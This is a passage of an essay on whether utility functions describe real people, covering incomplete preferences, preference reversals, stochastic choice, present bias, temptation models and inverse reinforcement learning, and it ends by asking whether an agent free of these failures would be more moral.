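Both functions rank the better-paid apprenticeship above the original one, so she prefers it. But one function ranks both apprenticeships above the degree and the other ranks both below it, so she has no preference between the degree and either apprenticeship, even with the extra £500. If she could say how much each function should count, she could average them into one and choose as the job-seeker does, but she has no such weights, so her preferences are incomplete.

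### Can an unranked pair lose her money?

Suppose the student already has the better-paid apprenticeship. Someone offers to swap it for the degree, and she agrees, since she has no preference between them. He then offers to swap the degree for the original, lower-paid apprenticeship, and she agrees for the same reason, which leaves her £500 a year worse off than when she started.

Alex, with his circular preferences among computers, wanted to make every trade, whereas the student merely had no objection to hers and so could refuse. She can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already given up. Under this rule, she would keep the degree when the second offer came, without having to rank it against the apprenticeship.

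The rule makes her choices depend on her past. If she had started with the degree, she could have accepted the original apprenticeship. Defenders of the money-pump argument may object, because it relies on the assumption that a rational agent considers only the options still open to her. But remembering what she gave up takes very little effort and saves her £500 a year, which seems a good reason to drop the assumption. Incomplete preferences therefore leave her open to loss if she chooses without memory or a plan, but they do not force her to lose.

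She kept the degree only because she was following her rule, so an observer who concluded that she preferred it to the apprenticeship would be wrong.

### Preferences made up on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets and to put a price on each bet. In one pair, the safer bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one of losing $1. The long shot gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but named a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite pattern was much rarer, so random slips can't explain the result. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the effect came from faults in the psychologists'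 methods, but they found it again.

This inconsistency could be expensive. Suppose a woman would buy or sell the long shot for $5 and the safer bet for $3.50, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $3.50. She ends up with neither bet and has lost $1.50.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people attend mainly to the odds when choosing, and start from the size of the prize when naming a price. If so, she may have had no preference between the bets until the question led her to one. But in 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced most such reversals to people putting too high a price on the long shot. She may therefore have a stable preference for the safer bet but be bad at turning it into dollars, which would be much weaker evidence that people make up their preferences.

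In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the students' valuations were consistent with one another although their general level depended on an irrelevant number.

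Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) later found very weak effects or none when they tried to use arbitrary numbers to influence what people would pay for goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, which measured how much people wanted to be paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and found a considerably smaller effect. An arbitrary number can probably shift what someone will pay for an unfamiliar object, but these results do not support the idea that people's valuations are arbitrary in general.

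Even a small effect of this kind limits what we can infer from consistency. We could fit a utility function to each student's answers, but we would have fitted a different one if her number had been different. So her answers might be perfectly coherent without reflecting any preference she had before the experiment.

### The same question and a different answer

People often choose differently when faced with the same options again. Economists usually describe this with a random utility model, which Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, summarise in one line. A person chooses x over y if

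u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0

where ε is a random error. In a common version of the model, the chance that she chooses x is 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))). If x is better by 3, she chooses it 95% of the time, but if it is better by only 0.1, she chooses it 52% of the time. She still has a utility function, but it fixes only how likely she is to choose each option. The same formula fits someone whose tastes shift slightly with her mood and someone whose tastes are stable but who misjudges them.

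In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested a third explanation, that people vary their answers on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose between two lotteries in each of ten questions, and repeated each question several times with other questions in between. In one question, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens with equal probability and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, almost only when neither lottery was clearly better.

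The students then answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would. A student whose mood affects her tastes should give the same answer each time, since her mood will hardly change in a few seconds. One who has trouble working out which lottery she likes better has no reason to work it out again. Yet 71% of the students varied their answers. Most of them said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often mentioning hedging or diversification. When the experimenters offered a coin toss between the two lotteries for one token, 29% of the students paid for it at least once.

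Nobody who maximises expected utility should pay for a coin toss to choose between two lotteries. If one lottery has a utility of 5 and the other 4, the toss has an expected utility of 4.5, which is worse than taking the better lottery. If the lotteries are tied, the toss is no better than either, and the fee makes it worse.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes that tastes do not change randomly between consecutive questions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues object that the hard questions were also those in which the two lotteries were closest in utility, and that there were no questions of intermediate difficulty, so ordinary error could explain why answers varied when the repetitions were far apart. In their new experiments, which included intermediate questions, people were less consistent the closer they were to indifference, as random utility models predict. The proportions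 in which people varied their answers also did not match the mixtures they chose when they could randomise openly.

In one of these experiments, people paid for a coin toss only 4.5% of the times they could. But 56 of the 221 participants, about a quarter, paid at least once, which is close to the earlier 29%. So most inconsistency across distant repetitions is probably error, while a minority of people sometimes want to randomise enough to pay for it. Error is a weaker explanation for why so many students varied their answers to consecutive questions they knew were identical.

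People who randomise on purpose may have incomplete preferences. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose between a certain sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing. On average, they wanted to randomise for every certain sum between $5.30 and $12. Like the student's apprenticeship, the certain sum could improve a good deal without settling the choice. But the experiment does not show whether these people have incomplete preferences or complete preferences that violate independence, in which case they may like a mixture because it protects them from being wholly wrong.

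Outside the laboratory, applicants in a German university admissions system submitted several rankings of universities at once, only one of which would count. Agranov and Ortoleva report that 14% of them submitted inconsistent rankings although they had no strategic reason to.

### Asking people how sure they are

Researchers can also ask people directly how well they know their own valuations. In an example from VoxEU, an economics website, someone says that a 70% chance of winning $20 is worth $13 to her, but thinks the true figure could be between $11 and $15. In the standard model, she would know the figure exactly.

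In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured how unsure people are of their own valuations. After people had said how much a lottery was worth to them, the economists asked how certain they were that its value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus that certainty. People were less than fully certain in 83% of their valuations. The scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70 when people faced the same lottery twice. People who were less certain also tended to change their valuations more between the two occasions, but that correlation was only 0.27, so people know only roughly how inconsistent they are.

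People who are less certain of their valuations respond less to the odds. Enke and Graeber estimate that when the chance of winning $20 rises from 10% to 90%, a fully certain person's valuation rises by about $11.70 on average, compared with about $6.30 for someone with a certainty score of 50%. These results suggest that people who are unsure stay close to a middling answer, although economists have often treated a weak response to the odds as a peculiar taste for risk.

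Someone who knows what she wants may still get a high score because she is unable to combine her tastes with the odds. People were also less than certain of 93% of their answers to questions about probability, which have correct answers and don't involve tastes.

The same ambiguity affects choices over time, where difficulty with the sums can make people look like hyperbolic discounters. In *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* (2022), Enke and Graeber note that people may not know how much they discount the future, or may know but struggle to apply it to a particular delay. In an earlier version of the study, *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (2021), they told participants that economists recommended the most patient choice. Participants who had been uncertain were twice as likely to revise their decisions towards that choice. Such revisions make much more sense for people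 who think they may have made a mistake than for people who simply want the money sooner.

### Choices that change the chooser

The job-seeker can try job B, and her tastes will be the same afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of the most important choices in life offer neither advantage. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, such as what durian tastes like. It is personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. Having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

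Paul argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child can't rely on the ordinary method of imagining what each life would be like and choosing the one she prefers. Before she has a child, she can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't say how much it is worth. Any value she does give it will reflect what she cares about now, which having the child may change. Paul suggests that she should decide instead whether she wants to find out what she would become.

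One objection is that the woman can learn from other people. The job-seeker could choose without imagining job B in detail, as long as she knew the chances that it would be worth 10 or 2 to her. A woman might estimate the same chances for parenthood from the reports of parents like her. Paul replies that these reports may not tell her how she herself will respond, and that someone who lets statistics settle such a personal matter gives up deciding for herself. The first point is a reason for caution, but people face the same difficulty with medical treatments and still use the evidence. The second seems too strong, since taking other people's experience seriously can be part of making up one's own mind. But parents' reports can't solve the problem of changing values, because parents judge parenthood by what they care about now that they have children.

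Richard Pettigrew addressed that problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposed that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman gives her past selves no weight, and now values life without a child at 6 and life with one at 3. If she has a child, she will come to value that life at 9, and if she doesn't, her values will stay as they are. With weight w on her future self, having a child is worth (1 − w) × 3 + w × 9 = 3 + 6w, and not having one is worth 6. She should have the child if w is more than ½.

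Her decision therefore depends on a weight that she cannot get from her preferences about the two lives. It also depends on comparing the 9 with the 6, although they come from selves with different values. She could try to fix a common scale with something like avoiding toothache, but this works only if she would care about it equally in either life.

Another objection is that weighting future selves can favour choices that make her easier to please. Suppose she now values a life spent counting blades of grass at 0, but a pill would make her value it at 20. With equal weights, taking the pill is worth 10, more than either of the lives she was considering. Pettigrew allows people to give less weight to selves they have little in common with, and if she gives the grass-counter a weight below 0.3, she should refuse the pill. But she may also have less in common with herself as a parent than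 with her present self, and would then have to work out how much less before deciding about the child.

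## Can a utility function be recovered from behaviour that departs from it?

Nora and Ines each eat a slice of cake that gives them 6 units of pleasure. Nora will later have a stomach ache that causes her 5 units of pain, and she has no present bias, so her β is 1. Ines's stomach ache will cause her 10 units of pain, but her β is ½, so it counts for only 5 when she decides. Both weigh 6 units of pleasure against 5 of pain and eat the cake. Nora gains 1 unit overall and Ines loses 4.

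Someone who saw only what they ate could not tell which of them was better off for eating the cake. Their choices would have differed a day earlier, when both the pleasure and the cost lay in the future. Nora would still have compared 6 with 5 and ordered the cake. For Ines, β would have halved both the pleasure and the cost, so she would have compared 3 with 5 and declined. So a woman who declines the cake on Monday and eats it on Tuesday is not like Nora.

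She might not be like Ines either. She may have been hungrier on Tuesday than she expected, or found it unpleasant to sit next to a cake and refuse it. Each explanation implies a different utility function, and whether she should have eaten the cake depends on which explanation is correct.

### When nobody asked in advance

Economists often have no advance choices to work with, only records of what people did. *Time Preferences* (Dean, 2022) cites a 1999 result by Robert Barro that shows how little such records can reveal. Suppose a woman lives off her savings indefinitely, and her utility each year is the logarithm of what she spends. If her β is ½ and her δ is 0.95, she spends 9.5% of her savings every year. A woman with no present bias and a δ of about 0.905 spends the same share, so their spending records would not distinguish them. But the present-biased woman would like her future self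 to spend only 5% a year, while the other woman is content with her spending.

The equivalence depends on logarithmic utility, but the problem extends beyond that case. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) describes it as "very challenging" to test for inconsistency using data on what people consumed but not on what they planned to consume. In *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, Cosaert and Potoms found that they could explain the spending of Spanish households without time inconsistency by allowing for the pleasure people take in looking forward to things.

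### Reversals without present bias

Advance choices are of limited help in recovering a utility function. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about a fifth wanted one when the day came. But Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, describe an imaginary population that behaves this way without present bias.

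On the day, each person has an 80% chance of finding the unhealthy snack better than the healthy one by 1 and a 20% chance of feeling so full that it is worse by 5. Someone who does not know how she will feel should choose the healthy snack in advance, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Suppose 38% of people do not know how they will feel and the other 62% do. Then 38% plus a fifth of 62%, or about 50%, choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day, only the 20% who feel full want it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

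This is far-fetched as an account of real snackers, since it requires most people to know a week ahead whether they will feel full. But Strack and Taubinsky prove that the difficulty is general. They consider a choice between two options, allow tastes to change in any pattern, and assume that the economist knows exactly how often the person chooses each option on the day. Her behaviour is then inconsistent with time-consistent expected utility only if she prefers one option in advance and always chooses the other on the day. If Ines declined the cake in advance but ate it on nine days out of ten, an economist could explain her advance choice by supposing that the cake would have made her very ill on the tenth.

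This also affects estimates of β. Strack and Taubinsky consider someone who plans to do half of a task in the first of two weeks but on average does only 45% of it then, roughly as in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment. Under one assumption about how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, her β is 0.82 if the difficulty of each week is a separate surprise, and 0.93 if a hard first week means that the second will probably be just as hard. Across all the assumptions they try, β ranges from 0.15 to 8.17. The highest figures arise only if a hard first week tends to be followed by an even harder one, which seems unusual, but the choices alone do not rule it out.

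The published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026), adds that economists can identify time inconsistency when people can price their options in something whose value to them will not change between the two dates, such as money in the distant future. A time-consistent person's price in advance should equal the average of her prices on the day, because surprises cancel out. Ines would pay 4 in advance to avoid the cake, but on the day she would pay 2 to eat it, since β halves the distant payment as well as the stomach ache. If her prices differed like this on average, changing tastes could not explain the difference.

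*Choice reversal without temptation* (Casari and Dragone, 2015) reports an experiment over several dates that found widespread choice reversals and a demand for flexibility. This suggests that many participants saw their later choices as a chance to adjust, since people who expected only to be tempted would have wanted fewer options.

### Rational addiction

Some economists respond to such behaviour by keeping the assumption that people maximise utility and giving a more detailed account of what people want. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy applied this approach to addiction. The addict in their theory, such as a smoker, has stable preferences, looks ahead and discounts exponentially. Her utility depends on what she consumes now and on a stock of past consumption, which grows when she smokes and shrinks when she stops. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes her worse off but also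 makes the next cigarette more valuable to her.

Suppose that for a young woman, smoking is worth 2 and not smoking is worth 0. If she smokes when young, then in middle age smoking will be worth 2 and not smoking −2. If she does not, then in middle age smoking will be worth 3 and not smoking 5. With a discount factor of 0.5, smoking throughout is worth 2 + 1 = 3 and never smoking is worth 2.5, so she smokes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 3.8 and 4.5, so she never starts. In middle age, the smoker can truthfully say that she would now be better off if she had never smoked. But she has carried out her plan exactly, and made no mistake judged by the preferences she had when young.

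The theory predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking now makes them want to smoke more then. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found this in 2001, using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. However, they showed that present-biased smokers who look ahead would respond in much the same way. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that smokers ignore the future, but does not show whether they resemble Nora or Ines. The difference matters because a tax could make a present-biased smoker better off by her own long-run standards, while a rational addict does not need that help.

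Other tests of the theory are less reliable. In 2004 Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the usual statistical test to national consumption figures and found that milk, eggs and oranges also seemed addictive.

In the theory of rational addiction, a smoker also has no reason to pay someone to hide her cigarettes. If she has a single consistent plan, an extra option can't make her worse off, since she can ignore it. Explaining why she might want fewer options requires a different kind of utility function.

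### Temptation as part of what a person wants

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, proposed one that ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which the person will choose later. Its value for a menu is

U(menu) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Lecture slides from Columbia University call u the "long run" utility and v the temptation utility. The person picks whatever has the highest u + v. She also pays a cost of self-control, which is the temptation value of the most tempting option minus that of the option she picks.

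Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 6. The table shows the values of different menus when the cake is mildly tempting (v = 3) and when it is very tempting (v = 5).

| Menu | Mildly tempting cake | Very tempting cake |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Cake only | 9 − 3 = 6 | 11 − 5 = 6 |
| Both | 10 − 3 = 7 (she eats the salad) | 11 − 5 = 6 (she eats the cake) |

When the cake is mildly tempting, taking it off the menu raises the menu's value from 7 to 10 because she no longer has to resist it, although she would not have eaten it. The β–δ formula does not capture this effect, because it implies that having the cake available does not lower the menu's value for someone who would choose the salad anyway.

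When the cake is very tempting, she orders salad if she has to decide in advance but eats the cake if she can choose at the table. The same ranking of menus explains both choices, though together they look like present bias. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) describe their model as time consistent and claim that, with a finite number of periods and options, it covers everything the β–δ model can explain. An economist who accepts their model can say that removing the cake makes her better off according to her one set of preferences. Under β–δ, her preferences in advance conflict with her preferences at the table, and the economist has to decide which to favour.

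Gul and Pesendorfer proved that if a person's choices between menus meet certain axioms, they reveal her long-run ranking, her temptations and how much utility she loses by resisting them. But this works only if she knows what will tempt her. If she plans to eat salad and doesn't foresee that cake will tempt her, she would value a menu with both as highly as one with only salad, and an economist would wrongly conclude that cake doesn't tempt her. Real choices between menus are also hard to interpret. Some gym members, for example, accepted both contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less.

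The approach could also become trivial, since one can always explain a choice by adding something to what the person wants. The axioms limit this by ruling out some preferences. For example, they don't allow a person to prefer a menu with both dishes to the salad alone and also to the cake alone. Someone who likes to keep her options open would break this rule.

### Welfare when choices conflict

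In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested judging people's welfare without first finding a utility function that explains all their choices. On their criterion, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. This must hold under every condition that affects her choice without changing what she gets, such as the order of the options or how far in advance she decides.

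Suppose the cake still gives Ines 6 but we vary the disutility of the stomach ache. She chooses the cake in advance if the disutility is below 6, and at the table if it is below 12. Eating it is therefore unambiguously better for her below 6 and unambiguously worse above 12. Between 6 and 12, a range that includes her actual disutility of 10, her choices conflict and the criterion doesn't determine whether she should eat the cake. With a β of 0.94, the average for money, her choices would conflict only between 6 and about 6.4, so the criterion is much more useful when people's inconsistencies are small.

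Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to narrow the gap by setting aside choices that demonstrably rest on a mistake. For example, American visitors to London sometimes look left, see no traffic, and step in front of a car coming from the right. Their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. In earlier work on addiction (2004), Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug cues can make the brain greatly exaggerate how much pleasure the drug will bring. If so, an addict who takes the drug after seeing a cue may be making a similar mistake.

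This is convincing when there is independent evidence of an error, as there is for the pedestrian, who did not know that the car was coming. Ines knows about her stomach ache and still chooses the cake at the table, so her choice is a mistake only if we already give more authority to what she wanted the day before. Many people would side with that earlier preference, and I would be surprised if Ines disagreed afterwards, but this is a judgement about which choices should count, and we cannot derive it from her choices alone.

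### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticised this approach. They argued that behavioural economists imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological errors prevent it from satisfying. On this view, correcting a person's choices means working out what the inner agent wants, which they called "preference purification". They saw no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

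Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. Even with all the relevant information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still feel more like eating whatever he sees first, and this would not be an error of reasoning. The display therefore need not be distorting a real preference, and removing his mistakes need not leave him with one ranking of cake and fruit, particularly if people partly construct their preferences when they choose.

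Sugden instead proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, whether or not their wants are consistent. On this view, the cafeteria should sell both cake and fruit and let the man choose. This avoids having to find his true preference, but is less helpful to someone who asks for an option to be removed. It also does not settle which dish the cafeteria should put at the front.

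Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that economists can try to correct people's choices without believing in an inner rational agent. They may only be using people's choices as fallible evidence of what would be good for them. This seems right, and it explains why correcting the pedestrian's choice is reasonable. But then economists cannot claim to be only reporting what people prefer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection remains strong wherever removing errors would leave several rankings equally possible.

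### Inferring preferences by machine

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn what people value by observing them. They represent a person's preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They represent her behaviour as a policy, which specifies what she does in each situation. Inferring the reward function from the policy is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have long studied a related problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two fields.

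To infer what people want from what they do, the machine needs a model of how their wants lead to their actions. Most methods assume that people choose the best option apart from random errors, as in the random utility model, so they are more likely to choose better options. A smoker who wants to stop but smokes every day does not fit this assumption. A machine using it would infer that she values smoking, because random errors would not favour cigarettes day after day.

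Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their behaviour. It compares many hypothetical people who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own preference reversals, and how often they make random errors. It uses Bayes' rule to find which of them best explain the behaviour.

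In one example, a woman sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers that she either makes many random errors or is a naive hyperbolic discounter, who prefers the café but did not foresee the temptation. If she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, she may be a sophisticated discounter, who does foresee it. But if that route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

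In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that he prefers doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café. The evidence for this reversal is weak, as 0.59 is not much above even odds. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain behaviour like the woman's, and the participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. But they had seen her go to the café twice, so they had reason to think that she liked it. Their agreement supports the program as a model of how people interpret one another, but does not show that either interpretation is true.

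### Why simplicity does not settle it

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases the program would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a machine cannot discover people's biases from data alone, however much it has. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. They assume that the machine already knows her environment and exactly what she would do in every situation.

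Any reward function at all is compatible with her behaviour, given a suitable planner. If Ines eats the cake, all of these descriptions fit:

- She wants the cake and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner makes her eat cake regardless.
- She wants to avoid the cake and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her.

When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any full description of a person's rewards and planner must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. But adding a few lines to a description of her behaviour, for example to say that she wants to do exactly what she does, turns it into a complete explanation.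 This is the trivial utility function again, and it is close to the simplest explanation available.

They also show that reversing all her rewards and making her planner pursue the opposite of its goals leaves her behaviour unchanged. These changes take very little extra code, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the opposite.

These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the description we would recognise as true is more complex than the trivial ones. Their grounds are that human biases are intricate and people disagree about what counts as irrational. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument about opposite rewards is damaging even without it.

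Asking Ines what she wants would help in practice, but the result would still apply. Her answers are also behaviour, and the machine has to assume that she generally means what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a normative assumption. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions. The result therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but it doesn't rule out learning them with the help of normative assumptions.

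Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner while assuming less about it. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that she is close to optimal or that the machine knows her true rewards in some of the tasks. In tests on simulated people, learning the bias sometimes helped, but the planning errors of the neural network they used outweighed the benefit. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns how people behave from cases where their rewards are known. With real people, somebody has to decide what the rewards in those cases are, and that decision introduces the normative assumption.

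### When the observer already knows the bias

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that a machine may be unable to recover a person's utility function from behaviour even if it knows how that person discounts the future. Their example is a woman who can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1, then exercise at a cost of 16, and later enjoy a benefit of 30. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. If she is naive, she buys the membership and does not use it, while if she is sophisticated, she foresees this and never buys it. A third type, whom Skalse and Abate call resolute, buys it and exercises as planned.

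Now compare the naive woman with someone who has the same discounting but simply likes owning a membership card and gets nothing from exercise.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes the card |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |

Both women buy the membership and go home. Even if they make random errors, they make them equally often, because each choice has the same discounted value to both. But without discounting, buying and exercising is worth 13 to the woman who wants to be fit, while the other woman still does best to buy the membership and go home. A machine designed to help them follow their long-run interests could not tell from their behaviour which woman to encourage to exercise.

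Skalse and Abate show that this kind of ambiguity is widespread. Their main results cover situations that end after a limited number of steps, and assume that the machine knows the person's discounting, her type, how often she makes random errors and exactly how she behaves. In nearly every such situation, if she discounts the first step of delay differently from an exponential discounter, her behaviour fits some reward functions under which an exponential discounter would have to act differently. But the result concerns one situation at a time. As with Nora and Ines, a well-chosen extra question can separate explanations that the original behaviour could not. If each woman were offered a binding contract to exercise before buying, the one who wants to be fit would accept and the one who likes the card would refuse.

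Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's behaviour can reveal more about her rewards than a rational person's, provided that the machine has the right model of her irrationality. If she always took the better of two options, her choices would show only which one she prefers, but if she makes random errors, her choices also show how much she prefers it, because her errors become rarer as the difference grows.

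They found similar effects in simulations of other biases. In one, a driver had to merge between two cars. A driver who planned far enough ahead merged in the same way whatever her preferred speed, so the machine learned almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, while one who cared less merged normally. This difference gave the machine about half the information it needed to tell four possible sets of preferences apart.

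The benefit disappears if the model is wrong. When the machine assumed that systematically biased people were only making random errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to avoid this.

People may also be learning how to get what they want while the machine observes them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They assume either that a person's average loss from not having followed the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that her behaviour settles into the usual pattern of noisy but sensible choice. Under these assumptions, they prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

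All of these guarantees depend on a correct model of the person, which is hard to check. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they could set their rewards and then test whether the machine had found them. They note that an experimenter studying real people would first have to infer the rewards from what the people did or said, and could make the same mistakes about their biases as the machine.

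## Would an agent free of these failures be more moral?

An agent who always follows a utility function does what she judges best, gives the present no extra weight and knows what she prefers. A passing mood or craving changes her choices only when it gives her a good reason to choose differently. We can call her an ideal agent whatever her ends are, whether she wants to house refugees or to own a yacht.

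An agent free of these failures would get more of what she wants than most people do, but it is less clear that she would treat other people better. That depends on whether losing these failures would change what she wants or only make her better at getting it.

### Relief work, fraud and theft

Suppose three people each have a β of ½ and do not otherwise discount the future:

- Rosa could volunteer after a flood. The work would cost her 4 now in effort, and the result would later be worth 6 to her, because she cares about the people it would help.
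- Victor could defraud a group of pensioners. Forging the documents would cost him 4 now in dull work, and the money would later be worth 6 to him.
- Leo could steal a bag from the next table in a café. The bag is worth 4 to him now, and the later penalty would cost him 6.

The table shows what happens if we remove their present bias.

| | With β = ½ | With β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief work | −4 + 3 = −1 (Rosa stays at home) | −4 + 6 = 2 (Rosa volunteers) |
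| Fraud | −4 + 3 = −1 (Victor does nothing) | −4 + 6 = 2 (Victor commits the fraud) |
| Theft | 4 − 3 = 1 (Leo steals the bag) | 4 − 6 = −2 (Leo leaves it) |

Patience leads to the relief work and the fraud but prevents the theft. It protects other people from wrongs that bring the wrongdoer immediate benefits and later harm, but exposes them to wrongs that take preparation. Its overall effect on people's conduct therefore depends partly on which kind of wrong is more common, a question for studies of crime and honesty.

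These three people are much more present-biased than average. With a β of 0.75, the average for rewards other than money, each would make the patient choice. But a bias of that size could still lead a would-be volunteer or embezzler to put off the first step for a long time.

Removing the other failures has equally mixed effects. Staying calm keeps a man from hitting his neighbour in a rage, but it may also keep a bailiff from being moved by a tenant's tears. An engineer may be unable to decide whether she cares more about her career or about strangers' safety. Once she decides, she might report a dangerous fault or hide it.

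Rosa and Victor have the same numbers, so patience can't explain why one of them is better than the other. They differ in how much they care about other people. Suppose the relief work is worth 12 to the flood victims, the fraud costs the pensioners 12, and *w* is the weight a person gives to other people's gains and losses compared with her own. A patient person then values the relief work at −4 + 12*w* and the fraud at 2 − 12*w*. Rosa has a *w* of ½, so the victims' gain is worth 6 to her, and Victor has a *w* of 0. A patient person volunteers if *w* is above ⅓ and commits the fraud if it is below ⅙.

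Removing present bias raises β to 1 but does not change *w*. Philosophers disagree about whether a *w* of 0 is itself a failure of reason.

### The cool scoundrel

Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), granted that moderation, self-control and calm deliberation are good in many respects. But he denied that they are good without qualification, because they can become very bad in someone who lacks a good will. He thought coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes. Victor illustrates both effects. He does no harm until he becomes patient, and most people would condemn months of careful forgery more severely than the impulsive theft of a bag.

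In *Strong-willed Akrasia*, Yao (2017) reaches a similar view of strength of will through a story about Tom Sawyer's cousin Mary. Tom dares her to steal Aunt Polly's pie. Mary thinks it would be wrong, doesn't even want the pie, and feels frightened and guilty, but she takes it anyway. Yao thinks Mary is both akratic and strong-willed, since she has to overcome fear and guilt to do what she judges she should not. On this account, strength of will is an executive virtue, like diligence or efficiency. It helps people carry out whatever they are trying to do, and a person can be kind without it.

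Mary's case also shows one way an ideal agent would be more reliable. An ideal agent never acts against her better judgement, so she would leave the pie alone if she judged, as Mary does, that taking it was wrong all things considered. Other people would be safe from any wrong she recognised and ruled out. This wouldn't protect Victor's pensioners, because he judges the fraud best.

Kant thought that acting immorally violates a requirement of reason, so Victor, however calm and patient, would not be fully rational. Kant's remark about the scoundrel therefore doesn't imply that reason is neutral between Rosa and Victor. The conclusion that the ideal agent is only more effective depends on a narrower view of what reason requires.

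### What reason can criticise

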